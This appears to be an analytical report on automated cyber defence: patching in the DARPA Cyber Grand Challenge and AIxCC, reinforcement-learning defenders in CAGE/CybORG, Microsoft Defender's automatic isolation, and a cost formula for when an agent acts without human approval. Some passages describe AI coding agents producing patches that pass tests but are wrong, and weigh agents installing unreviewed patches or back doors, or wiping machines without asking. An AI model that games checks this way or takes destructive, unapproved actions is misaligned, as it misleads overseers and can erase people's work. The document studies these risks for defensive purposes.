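Mayhem's designers were wary of patches. According to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), if a patch slowed a program by more than 5 percent, it could be better to keep the flawed original unless someone was attacking it. Mayhem patched only ten programs. It then suffered a failure and landed its last successful exploit in round 49. It still won, although from then on it scored almost exactly what an idle system would have.

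Another system generally waited for signs of a successful attack before it replaced a program. Its team had removed, at the last minute, the code for responding to poor availability, so it left broken patches in place. Xandra, which finished second, was the best at preventing exploits and second best at keeping programs available, according to *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser, 2018). The Shellphish team guessed that Xandra could detect when rivals were exploiting it and patched only then.

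Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recall in *Mechanical Phish* that their team, Shellphish, decided to patch everything a few hours before the contest started, encouraged by how well their patches seemed to work. They expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of the programs, but rivals exploited 20 of 82, or 24 percent.

The patches were also worse than expected. In earlier trials, fewer than 2 percent had broken a program or slowed it too much, so the team dropped its own testing of patches during the final. Mechanical Phish patched 78 programs and had to withdraw 17 of the patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down. Shellphish put the loss from downtime after patches at about 17,000 points, and later recalculated its score under other strategies:

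| Mechanical Phish's strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every program (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

*the only winning move* also gives an idle system 258,500 points, enough for third place and its $750,000 prize. The totals differ because Shellphish assumed that once an exploit had worked on a program, it would work against the idle system in every later round, while the blog post counted only rounds in which an exploit succeeded against a competitor. Either total may be too high, because an exploit that failed against patched rivals might have worked on an idle system.

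Mechanical Phish's patches gave some protection. Counting each program at most once per round, rivals exploited Mechanical Phish's programs 68 times and Mayhem's 160 times. At 100 points per exploit, Mayhem lost about 9,200 more points to exploits than Mechanical Phish did, a little over half of what Mechanical Phish lost to downtime.

### How often attacks must come before patching pays

The contest data allow a rough estimate of when patching everything would have paid. Suppose a program has *n* rounds left after its patch goes live. Rivals would exploit the original in a share *p* of those rounds, and the patched version stops every attack but runs at availability *a*. The patch is worth installing if

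*n* × (100 × *p* − 200 × (1 − *a*)) > 200.

The average program was in play for 17 rounds, so *n* is about 15 for a system that patches early. A flawless patch is worth installing if *p* is above 13 percent, but a patch that reduces availability by 5 percent is worth installing only if *p* is above 23 percent. The blog post's totals imply that *p* was about 18 percent, so patching every program could have been worthwhile with excellent patches but not with slightly flawed ones.

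Rivals concentrated their attacks on a few programs, which made selective patching much more attractive. A system that patched only the 20 programs rivals exploited would have lost about 4,000 points to downtime, although no system could have known in advance which ones they were.

The idle system did well in the final partly because attacks were rare. In the qualifying round, the organizers attacked every program themselves, and anyone who submitted the original unchanged scored zero. An internet server with a publicly known flaw is in a situation closer to the qualifying round than to the final, so the 2016 result is a weak argument for leaving such a server unpatched. It better supports matching the speed of patching to the chance of an attack.

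That chance is difficult to estimate. Shellphish considered patching only after a successful attack, but found such attacks hard to detect. In hindsight, its best strategy was to patch a program when Mechanical Phish could exploit it, because rivals probably could too. A company's agent could similarly try to exploit a copy of the company's server before deciding whether a patch is worth interrupting service.

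### Repairing real software in 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software written in C and Java, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. The organizers planted 63 flaws in it. Seven finalist systems, all using large language models, worked for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis co-written by a member of the winning Team Atlanta, reports that each system could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

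Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The patched flaws were 68 percent of all those planted and 80 percent of those found. DARPA also counted 18 real, unplanted flaws and 11 patches for such flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per task. Slides from AIxCC, the contest's organizers, define a task as any successful proof of a flaw, patch, assessment of a bug report or bundle of related findings, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The same slides put total spending at $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws (43 planted and 11 real) that DARPA counted as patched. This figure includes the cost of finding the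 flaws and of seven systems doing much of the same work, so a single system might cost less per flaw.

### How the judges decided that a patch was correct

The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) describes a patch as a change to the source code that removes a flaw while preserving what the software is meant to do. Each system submitted its patch as a list of changed lines, and the organizers judged it as follows:

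1. They applied the changes to the source code and built the program.
2. They ran all the available functional tests.
3. After the deadline, they ran the inputs known to trigger the flaw, including those found by rival systems. The patch had to stop all of them.
4. They could then review the patch further for quality.

A system could not pass by changing the tests. Using rivals' inputs also made it harder to pass with a patch that blocked one attack but left the flaw open to others.

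The 2025 contest penalized wrong submissions only lightly. The organizers multiplied a system's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system that was wrong half the time therefore lost only about 6 percent of its score, and a patch that failed the functional tests did not count against its accuracy. In 2016, a patch that broke a program completely earned nothing for as long as it stayed installed.

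Both rules suited what the systems were doing, because proposing a bad patch wastes a reviewer's time, while installing one can stop a service. The 2025 results therefore provide little evidence about whether a system should install its own patches. The maintainers of real projects also kept that decision, since DARPA was passing the real flaws to them.

Accuracy still affected the prizes. Theori would have finished second without penalties, but it lost 16.3 points and came third. Zhang and colleagues report that 32 percent of Theori's patches were accurate, compared with 84 percent for Team Atlanta and 79 percent for Trail of Bits, which took second place. The judges also counted unnecessary duplicates as inaccurate, so Theori's figure does not mean that two-thirds of its patches would have broken something.

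Shellphish returned for the 2025 final and had an accuracy of 100 percent. Its new system filtered patches strictly and tested each patched program on generated inputs for five minutes to see whether it still crashed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the accuracy partly to this filtering and partly to the particular challenges that the system patched.

### Patches that pass the tests and change the program

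After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, to two simpler AI agents. These were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent specialized in security patches. Each agent ran three times, and two people reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks.

Claude Code produced patches that passed those checks for 53 flaws, but the reviewers found a correct one for only 33. For the other 20, or 38 percent, every patch that passed was wrong. MultiRetrieval produced passing patches for 57 flaws, of which 31 had a correct patch and 26, or 46 percent, did not. The language models cost about $340 in total, and the human review took two person-weeks.

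Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, if a program could get stuck in an endless loop, an agent might just cap the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked one way of triggering a flaw but left another open. A patch for an image library stopped a crash but produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures. A patch for a file-compression library was meant to block dangerous links inside archives, but it also rewrote harmless ones.

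Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the tests can still miss any change in behavior that the test writers did not think to check.

Reinstalling the old version does not fix errors in pictures or folders that the patched version has already produced. Operators may miss these errors during a staged rollout if they monitor only for crashes.

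### Patching in 2026

DARPA added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate their systems into real critical software. Zhang and colleagues describe several obstacles to wider use. The contest systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, but many open-source developers need a system that runs cheaply on one machine. Projects also have to decide how an agent's patch reaches a maintainer who can approve it.

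Maintainers are already short of time. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes a flood of AI-written bug reports after organizations began to use Anthropic's Mythos and similar models on open-source software. Several bug bounty programs have either shut down or stopped accepting AI-written reports. Developers are willing to release fixes, but sorting the reports takes so long that it may start to delay the fixes.

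An agent that installed patches without review would avoid this queue, but it could install the kind of error that the human reviewers caught. It could also install a back door if it accepted outside patches because they passed its tests. In 2016, several teams hid back doors in their patched programs in case a rival copied the programs, though none did.

The risk of leaving a vendor's patch uninstalled grows over time as more attackers get tools that exploit the flaw, while the risk of installing it falls as other customers discover its faults. The best time to install is roughly when the two risks are equal. If AI helps attackers write exploits sooner, that time comes earlier, when fewer customers have tried the patch. Patching sooner therefore raises the risk of downtime, even if the patches are no worse than before.

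When an agent writes a patch for its own company's server, no other customer has tried it. The company can partly test the patch by running the old and new versions side by side on copies of the same requests and comparing their responses, which should differ only for requests that exploit the flaw. In 2016, Mayhem similarly generated test cases from each original program and replayed them on the patched version.

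## Simulated defenders that choose between removing malware and rebuilding a machine

DARPA's 2016 contest penalized systems for the downtime their patches caused. The CAGE Challenges, a series of public contests, penalize a defender for rebuilding a machine. A rebuild interrupts the people who use the machine, but it removes attackers that a simple cleanup can't. Most contestants use reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays through many simulated attacks and learns to favor the actions that score best.

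The contests come from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defense research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the first contest appeared in August 2021 and the second in April 2022. They take place in the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), which can simulate a network by recording each machine's state and who controls it, without running real computers.

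### The network and the moves in Challenge 2

Challenge 2 has the simplest rules of the widely studied versions. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a factory network in three parts. The first contains five user machines, and the second contains three servers and the defender's computer. The third contains three operational computers and the operational server, which the factory needs to function.

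The attacker starts with full control of one user machine, which the defender cannot clean, and tries to reach the operational server. The B-line attacker knows part of the network's layout and takes the shortest route. The Meander attacker takes over each part of the network before moving to the next. The Sleep attacker does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

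A run lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps. At each step the defender chooses one of 145 actions, most of which apply to a particular machine. It can analyze the machine, set up a decoy service to delay the attacker, or use one of two cleaning actions:

- Remove kills malicious processes and costs nothing. It works only while the attacker has an ordinary user's rights, and fails once the attacker has full control.
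- Restore returns the machine to a known clean state. It works even against an attacker with full control, but costs one point. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains the charge as a stand-in for disruption to a working system.

The defender's score for each step is

−0.1 × *h* − *s* − *r* − 10 × *d*.

Here the attacker fully controls *h* ordinary machines, not counting the one it started with, and *s* servers. The value of *r* is 1 if the defender used Restore, and *d* is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. A perfect score is zero.

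### A short episode

Suppose the attacker goes through one of the three middle servers to reach the operational server. The two sides take turns, and the simulator counts penalties after the defender's move. Left alone, the attacker does the following:

1. It breaks into the middle server with an ordinary user's rights.
2. It gains full control of that server.
3. It finds the machines on the operational network.
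4. It finds the services running on the operational server.
5. It breaks into the operational server.
6. It gains full control there.
7. It disrupts the operational server.
8. It disrupts the server again.

A defender that does nothing loses 7 points for the middle server, 3 for control of the operational server and 20 for the two disruptions, 30 in all. A single action on the middle server changes the total as follows, if the attacker does not come back:

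| Defender's action | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Remove in step 1 | 0 |
| Restore in step 1 | 1 |
| Remove in step 2 | 30, because it fails |
| Restore in step 2 | 1 |
| Restore in step 4 | 3 |

Removing malware is better than rebuilding the machine in step 1, but it is useless from step 2 onward. In the contest, the attacker can try again after either action, so a defender may have to clean the same machine repeatedly.

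The defender also has to act without knowing for certain how far the attacker has got. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker already has full control of a server. If the attacker does, Remove fails, and the defender loses one point for the extra step the attacker spends in control and another for the Restore that follows. Trying Remove first therefore has an expected loss of 2*p* points. Restoring at once loses one point, so trying Remove first is better if *p* is below one half. On a user machine the extra step loses only 0.1 points, so Remove is the better first try until *p* reaches about 91 percent. The attacker can use the extra step to move further into the network, which is a reason to restore at somewhat lower probabilities than these.

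The penalties also give the defender an incentive to leave user machines under the attacker's control. Each such machine deducts 0.1 per step, so a Restore improves the score only if more than ten steps remain, unless the attacker would use that machine to reach a server.

### How the leading agents played

Kiely and colleagues ran each entry 1,000 times against each attacker at each length. The best entry against B-line lost 11 to 12 points in 100 steps. It combined several groups of trained networks that voted on each action. The best entry against Meander lost about 17 points. It identified the attacker and then handed control to a network trained against that attacker. The organizers' rule-based agent, "Heuristic Restore", lost 184 and 193 points in the 100-step runs, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). It could restore at most once per step, so at least 84 points of each loss were for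 damage by the attacker.

Nearly all the entries scored a perfect zero against Sleep, which means they never rebuilt a machine when there was no attack. This is encouraging because the simulated users also generate false alarms.

The best agent against B-line relied on decoys, while the best agent against Meander mostly analyzed machines and removed the attacker before it gained full control. Each Restore deducts one point, and the best agent against B-line lost fewer than 12 points in 100 steps, so it must have restored machines fewer than 12 times per run on average. The same agent used Restore more often against Meander.

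### Challenge 4: rebuilding clean machines

Challenge 4 has a larger network, five defenders working as a team and runs of 500 steps. Restore now takes five steps and Remove three, and a defender can do nothing else during that time. The team loses points when simulated users cannot work or reach services. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that the team also loses one point for each Restore, a penalty missing from the scoring tables in the contest's instructions.

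The winning team lost 113.81 points per run. KEEP, whose code is public, came fifth, losing 193.68. A team that does nothing loses about 6,593. H-MARL Expert, released after the contest, loses about 130.

Rice and colleagues checked KEEP's Restores against the simulator's record of which machines the attacker actually held. KEEP made 77 Restores per run, but only 45.6 percent were on machines the attacker held, so it rebuilt about 42 clean machines per run. This was still much better than choosing at random, because the attacker held only about 19 percent of the machines KEEP could restore.

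H-MARL restored machines about half as often as KEEP and lost fewer points. About 75 percent of its cleaning actions (Restores and Removes combined) were on compromised machines, compared with 33 percent of KEEP's. A good defense in this simulation therefore does not require frequent rebuilding.

The same study tested a scripted supervisor that knew which machines were compromised and ordered the agents to restore them. If an agent was still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discarded the order without an error message but still deducted the penalty for a Restore. Against an unusually destructive attacker, only 60.5 percent of the orders to KEEP and 35.8 percent of those to H-MARL took effect. Holding each order until the agent was free improved the score by 173 points per run with KEEP and 316 with H-MARL. An override for a real security agent should confirm whether each order ran.

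### Language models as defenders

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested language models in Challenge 4 without training them on the game. A team run entirely by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lost 2,547 points on average across several attackers, while a team running a retrained version of KEEP lost 493. Against one attacker, the language-model team did worse than no defenders. The researchers partly blame the scoring, which measures lost service and gives little weight to an intruder who gains control without disrupting anything.

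The language models were also slow. The experiments took about 78 minutes with GPT-4o-mini and 45 seconds with KEEP. The simulator waits for each decision, so this delay did not affect the scores, but a real attacker would continue the attack while the model decided.

In another test, OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the language models that were each teamed with four KEEP agents. It set up decoys and analyzed machines but avoided Restore, possibly because its instructions warned that restoring could interrupt users. The instructions did not mention the scoring, under which a Restore lost only one point. Avoiding Restore would suit an office where a rebuild destroys a day's work, but in the simulation it left the agent unable to evict an attacker who had full control.

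Each experiment had only two runs, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. Rice and colleagues also point out that the instructions omitted the option to wait. The agent kept issuing orders while it was busy, and the simulator discarded them.

*Ask the Expert* (2026) uses a language model to advise a learning agent during training on Challenges 1 and 2, recommending whether to analyze, clean or restore particular machines. When there is no current advice, the method slightly favors rebuilding, with a default weight of 0.1 for Restore and 0.05 for Remove.

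### What happens when the price of Restore changes

*Markov Decision Process to Enforce Moving Target Defence Policies* (2019), which does not use CybORG, provides the most direct test of how the penalty for a reset affects a defender's choice. In its small mathematical model, the defender can wait, defend or reset the system. As the penalty rises, the best choice switches from resetting to defending at a definite point. At a still higher penalty, even waiting is better than resetting, because the reset does more harm than the attack.

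In CybORG the evidence is less clear. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) rescaled the penalties of Challenge 2 in several ways. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, call those results inconclusive. They trained new agents on a corrected version of Challenge 2, some with the standard scoring and some with simpler scoring that put no price on Restore. The table gives the average number of Restores in 100 steps against B-line:

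| Scoring during training | User machines | Middle servers | Operational server | All Restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one point per Restore | 16.3 | 57.4 | 11.9 | 85.6 |
| Reward while the attacker is confined to the user machines | 62.9 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 66.3 |
| Penalty when the attacker disrupts the operational server | 6.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
| Both the reward and the penalty | 62.9 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 75.2 |

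Agents that were not penalized for restoring machines did so less often than agents that were. Bates and colleagues suggest that the standard penalties discouraged agents from restoring user machines, where one Restore carries the same penalty as ten steps of attacker control, and that this let the attacker keep returning to the servers. Agents trained only with the reward kept the attacker off the middle servers much better, but let it disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03 under the standard scoring.

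The rest of the scoring also changed, so this does not show that removing the penalty for Restores makes agents restore less. The agents with standard scoring also played poorly. They lost about 99 points per run, 86 of them for Restores, while the best contest entry lost 11 or 12 against the same attacker. An agent that had learned the game well might respond to the penalty quite differently.

Rice and colleagues' Challenge 4 results allow another rough check. In one test, a rule that could see which machines were compromised overrode KEEP and restored them. Before the penalty for Restores, the combination scored 31.4 points better than KEEP alone. Its extra Restores lost it 36.9 points, so it finished 5.5 points behind, well within the margin of error. With a penalty below about 0.85 points per Restore, the combination would have finished ahead. Which defender looks better therefore depends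 on the designers' choice of a one-point penalty, which they did not base on the cost of rebuilding a real machine.

### What the simulation leaves out

Challenge 2 also gives the same penalty for restoring a user's laptop as for restoring the server that runs the factory. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) took a more realistic approach when it added isolation to the game. The defender loses 0.2 points for isolating a user machine, 0.4 for a middle server and 0.5 for an operational machine. The attacker's foothold survives isolation, so the defender still has to clean the machine before reconnecting it. Agents learned about as well with the added actions as without them, but the study does not report how often they chose isolation over Restore.

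A more serious gap is that Restore never destroys anything of value. A clean copy always exists, the rebuild always works, and the simulator does not track documents or unsaved work. On a real computer, a rebuild can erase everything created since the last backup, which makes it a destructive action. Because the simulated rebuild causes only an interruption and a fixed penalty, an agent cannot learn to save a user's files first or to hesitate when there is no backup.

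False alarms matter in the simulation, where KEEP makes 42 needless rebuilds per run, but each is a separate mistake about one machine. The defender in Challenge 2 acts on one machine at a time, and the scoring has no extra penalty for losing many at once. If a faulty rule marked all 13 machines for rebuilding, the defender would take 13 steps to rebuild them and lose 13 points in Restore penalties, little more than the penalty for one disruption of the operational server. By contrast, McAfee's faulty rule in 2010 hit thousands of machines within hours, and hospitals had to turn patients away.

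Small differences in score mean little. *CybORG++* (2024) found that several of the defender's actions in the original Challenge 2 did not work as intended. In Challenge 4, chance can shift KEEP's average over 100 runs by more than the 4.65 points that separated the top two teams.

Tholl and colleagues write that nobody uses agents trained in CybORG on working networks, and Rice and colleagues know of no organization that uses a response policy learned this way. The simulator's designers could still adapt it to test whether an agent handles destructive actions sensibly. They could give each machine unsaved work that Restore would erase, and give the agent a low-penalty action that copies the work first. They could also add a detection error that affects every machine of the same type.

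## Automatic isolation during an attack: Microsoft Defender and the cost of waiting

Agents trained in CybORG have stayed in the simulator, but Microsoft Defender already cuts off computers and accounts on working networks without asking anyone. This feature, which Microsoft calls automatic attack disruption, stops an intruder from spreading and leaves the cleanup to staff. The argument for it is that waiting too long to isolate a compromised laptop can do far more harm than isolating the wrong one. A short formula makes this comparison exact and helps identify machines for which the argument fails.

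### What Defender looks for and what it does

Antivirus software often acts on a single sign, such as a file's hash. Attack disruption looks for several signs that fit together. Microsoft describes three stages:

1. Defender combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident.
2. It identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls and is using to spread.
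3. It contains or disables them.

A login from an unusual place proves little, since the employee may be traveling. If the same account then tries to encrypt files on ten other computers, an attack is far more likely. Defender can respond in five ways:

| Action | What happens | What a harmless user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other computers running Defender refuse to communicate with it | Its links to those computers |
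| Isolate a device | The computer itself drops nearly all traffic except to security services | Email, shared files and anything else on the network |
| Contain a user | Protected computers refuse the account's logins and file access | Some remote access; the account itself stays active |
| Disable a user | The company's directory suspends the account | Everything the account opens, including automated jobs |
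| Contain an internet address | Protected computers block traffic from that address | Access from every device that shares the address |

Defender isolates a device by acting on the device itself, but it contains a device from the outside, so it can contain machines that do not run Defender. Microsoft added automatic isolation as a preview in May 2026. The isolation ends automatically after a set period unless staff end it sooner, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

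Defender can also act on machines that have shown no sign of attack. After Defender contains a machine or account, its predictive shielding feature estimates where the attacker will go next and blocks particular techniques there, such as restarting a computer in safe mode to bypass its protection. The evidence about each of these machines is weaker, but most employees would never notice the restriction.

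### What 99 percent confidence means

Microsoft requires at least 99 percent confidence for containment. It defines confidence as precision, the share of a detector's hits that are real attacks. Precision is the right measure because it reflects how rare attacks are, unlike a detector's error rate on harmless records.

New detectors first run in audit mode, and Microsoft then releases them gradually. In 2023, a faulty Defender update deleted customers' shortcuts, which gave them good reason to want such precautions.

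Microsoft measures the precision of its own detectors, using machine learning, evidence from its other products and its experts' judgment to sort hits into real attacks and false alarms. If these share a detector's blind spot, Microsoft can count a false alarm as a real attack, and the error won't lower the measured precision. An average over many customers can hide one company whose unusual software triggers far more false alarms than most. Precision also doesn't account for attacks that Defender missed.

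In November 2025 Microsoft reported that attack disruption had disabled nearly half a million compromised accounts "in recent months". At that scale, even a 1% error rate would mean that it disabled about 5,000 accounts nobody had broken into.

### The separate settings for files and programs

Defender also investigates alerts and removes what it finds, and a different set of controls decides which of those actions need approval. Customers choose one of five levels for each group of devices:

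| Automation level | What Defender may remediate alone | What needs approval | Does attack disruption still act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Anything it judges malicious | Nothing | Yes |
| Semi, core folders | Files outside system folders such as the Windows directory | Files in those folders | Yes |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Files in temporary and download folders | Files anywhere else | Yes |
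| Semi, all folders | Nothing | Every remediation action | Yes |
| No automated response | Nothing, because no automatic investigation runs | Nothing | No |

As the last column shows, the "semi" levels let attack disruption proceed without approval, which Microsoft explains in its setup instructions. This may surprise a company that requires approval for all folders. Its staff must approve each file removal, so it might assume that Defender does nothing without a person's consent. Only the lowest level exempts a group of devices from attack disruption, and it also switches off automatic investigation for them.

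The middle levels use a file's location as a rough guide to how much harm a mistake would do. This makes some sense for svchost.exe, the file that McAfee's software removed in 2010. It is in a Windows system folder, so under the core-folder setting Defender would need approval to remove it if an investigation wrongly judged it malicious. But a hospital's patient records program is probably outside the Windows directory, and the same setting would let Defender remove parts of it without approval.

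Requests for approval expire after seven days, and Microsoft treats an expired request as a refusal, so the malware stays where it is. Microsoft recommends full automation, citing a finding that customers who used it had 40 percent more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels of automation. Some of that difference is bound to come from unanswered requests. The figure also doesn't count harmless files removed by mistake, and preventing those removals is the main reason to require approval.

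Microsoft's list of remediation actions that staff can undo covers isolating a device, quarantining a file, stopping a service, disabling a driver and removing a registry key or scheduled task. It does not include killing a process, so Microsoft's general statement that staff can undo a remediation action if necessary is too broad.

### Exemptions and reversals

Administrators can exempt particular accounts and internet addresses from attack disruption. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because Defender cannot contain an exempt account or machine. To opt out altogether, a customer has to open a support case and give a reason. Defender then still sends alerts but takes no action.

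To reverse an action, an analyst opens the incident, selects the machine or account, and releases or enables it. Microsoft warns analysts to finish investigating first, since an early release could let the attacker continue. A newer display shows the actions still in force, which matters in a large company where some have already expired.

Another program can also reverse one of Defender's actions by accident. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that during an attack, such a script could re-enable an account that Defender had disabled.

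### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft's most detailed example comes from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program called mshta.exe to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Microsoft gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise alerts |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the computer |
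| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts |
| 09:25:28 | The computer is off the network |

Defender's decision took 102 of the 128 seconds, and isolation took only 12 seconds once the procedure started. An analyst who had to read the alerts, check the machine and approve the action would have struggled to finish in two minutes, even if already at a desk.

The response time is measured from the first alert, but the attack may have begun much earlier. Microsoft's account says in one part that the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, and in another that it was opened at about 09:23. If the earlier range is right, the attacker's code could have been on the computer for up to 53 minutes before Defender detected it. Microsoft saw no attempt to reach other machines before or after the isolation, so it is unclear how much the isolation prevented.

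Microsoft's broader figures are also self-reported. It puts the average time to disrupt ransomware at three minutes and says the feature has saved more than 270,000 devices. Counting a device as saved requires an estimate of what would have happened without Defender, and the announcement doesn't explain how that estimate was made. Cyber Security News relays a figure of about 35,000 disrupted incidents a month. The same article credits Defender with a 300 percent decrease in the likelihood of successful encryption attacks, which is impossible because a likelihood can't fall by more than 100 percent.

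*Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (Fenigshtein, 2025) describes the case that comes closest to a comparison. The company under attack used Defender on some of its domain controllers (the servers that check everyone's logins) and a rival product on others. The attacker encrypted only those with the rival product. This suggests that Defender helped, but Microsoft picked the case, and the two groups of servers may have differed in other ways.

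Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have published a false-alarm rate for attack disruption. Outside commentary is mostly practical advice. For example, trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* recommends planning for a wrongly isolated machine before switching the feature on.

### How long attackers take to spread

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time between first accessing a network and moving to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, which it describes as 65 percent faster than in 2024, implying a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (SecurityBrief US, 2026) reports that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds and that in another intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike benefits from alarming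 figures because it sells fast response, but it also sees a great many intrusions.

Defender's 128-second response at QNET would have been fast enough against an average intruder but far too slow against the fastest one. Automatic isolation therefore does not replace measures taken before an attack, such as dividing a network into segments.

AI has made attackers faster still. On 30 November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools such as ARTEX and Cairn in which language models carry out stages of an attack. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) says the agency has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports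 that Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours.

CISA finds that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but use the same tactics and vulnerabilities as before. If so, isolating a machine still works against them, provided it happens soon enough. Among other steps, the agency tells organizations to designate "authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions". These users are people, so CISA is not asking organizations to hand the decision to software. But it is asking them to approve the actions before an attack, and a company that has already agreed to isolate any laptop that meets certain conditions has less reason to wait for a person to act.

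Small organizations may have nobody available to trigger isolation manually. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens warns that rural hospitals and water utilities may have only a few IT staff and nobody watching alerts at night (quoted in Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

### When to act without asking

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *W* the loss from waiting for a person if it is, and *C* the cost of the action if it is not. Acting at once is better than waiting when

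*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which the agent should act alone, *C* / (*C* + *W*).

Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that an intruder controls an employee's laptop. If the agent is right, waiting would cost $200,000. If the laptop is clean, isolating it would cost $2,000 in lost work, while wiping it would cost $2 million because it holds the only copy of valuable data.

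| Action | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of a mistake | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | $180,000 | $200 | 1% |
| Wipe | $180,000 | $200,000 | 91% |

The agent should isolate the laptop immediately and ask before wiping it. The case for isolation holds even if the agent is only 50 percent sure, because the expected loss from waiting would be $100,000, while the expected cost of isolating the laptop by mistake would be $1,000.

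The loss from waiting depends on how quickly a person responds. In a rough model, an intruder who has not yet spread is equally likely to do so in any minute, and takes 29 minutes on average. The chance of a spread within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/29), or 7 percent in 128 seconds, 29 percent in ten minutes and 87 percent in an hour. If a spread costs $250,000, waiting an hour for a person instead of 128 seconds for software adds about $200,000 to the expected loss, the figure in the example. Waiting ten minutes for an analyst adds about $55,000. In that case the agent needs to be about 4 percent sure before it isolates the laptop, which is still a very low bar.

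By this standard, Microsoft's requirement of 99 percent is extremely cautious. It would suit a company for which a wrong isolation costs 99 times as much as waiting. Microsoft may be this cautious because it sets a single threshold for customers with very different machines, and because a low threshold produces many mistakes. An agent that acted on every alert with a 1 percent chance of being real would isolate 99 clean laptops for each infected one. Employees would look for ways around it, and the $2,000 figure doesn't include the cost of that. With a threshold between 1 and 99 percent, most companies could probably let Defender isolate ordinary laptops on weaker evidence than it now requires.

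### Wiping a machine that is already isolated

The same formula gives a bad answer about wiping once the agent is more certain. At 99 percent certainty, the expected loss from waiting is $198,000 and the expected cost of a mistake is $20,000, so by the formula the agent should wipe the laptop without asking.

Wiping should be compared with isolating the laptop first, which prevents most of the loss, rather than with doing nothing. Suppose malware could still do $10,000 of damage on the isolated laptop while a person decides. Wiping immediately would then save at most $10,000. At 99 percent certainty, the expected saving is $9,900 and the expected cost is $20,000, so the agent should wait. It would have to be more than 99.5 percent sure to wipe the laptop without waiting for a person. If isolation stopped all further damage, no certainty short of 100 percent would be enough.

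Isolation also makes wiping safer because it gives staff time to copy the disk first. With a copy, a mistaken wipe wastes a few hours instead of costing $2 million. CISA wants teams to practice collecting disk images and memory captures quickly, and an isolated laptop that is still running has its memory intact.

The formula favors asking because it assumes the person always rejects a wrong action. If tired analysts approve half of the mistaken requests to wipe, the expected benefit of asking in the original example falls from $200,000 to $100,000, which is less than the $180,000 lost by waiting. After isolation, asking is still clearly better, because the expected loss from the delay is only $9,000.

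### The same mistake on many machines

Each decision so far has concerned one laptop, but a faulty detector can flag all of a company's laptops at once, as happened to McAfee's customers in 2010.

Suppose that one detection flags *N* laptops and is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them. The agent is again 90 percent sure, and a real attack would cost $200,000 in total if it waited. A mistake now costs $2,000 × *N*. Isolating all of them is better than waiting only if

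0.1 × $2,000 × *N* < $180,000,

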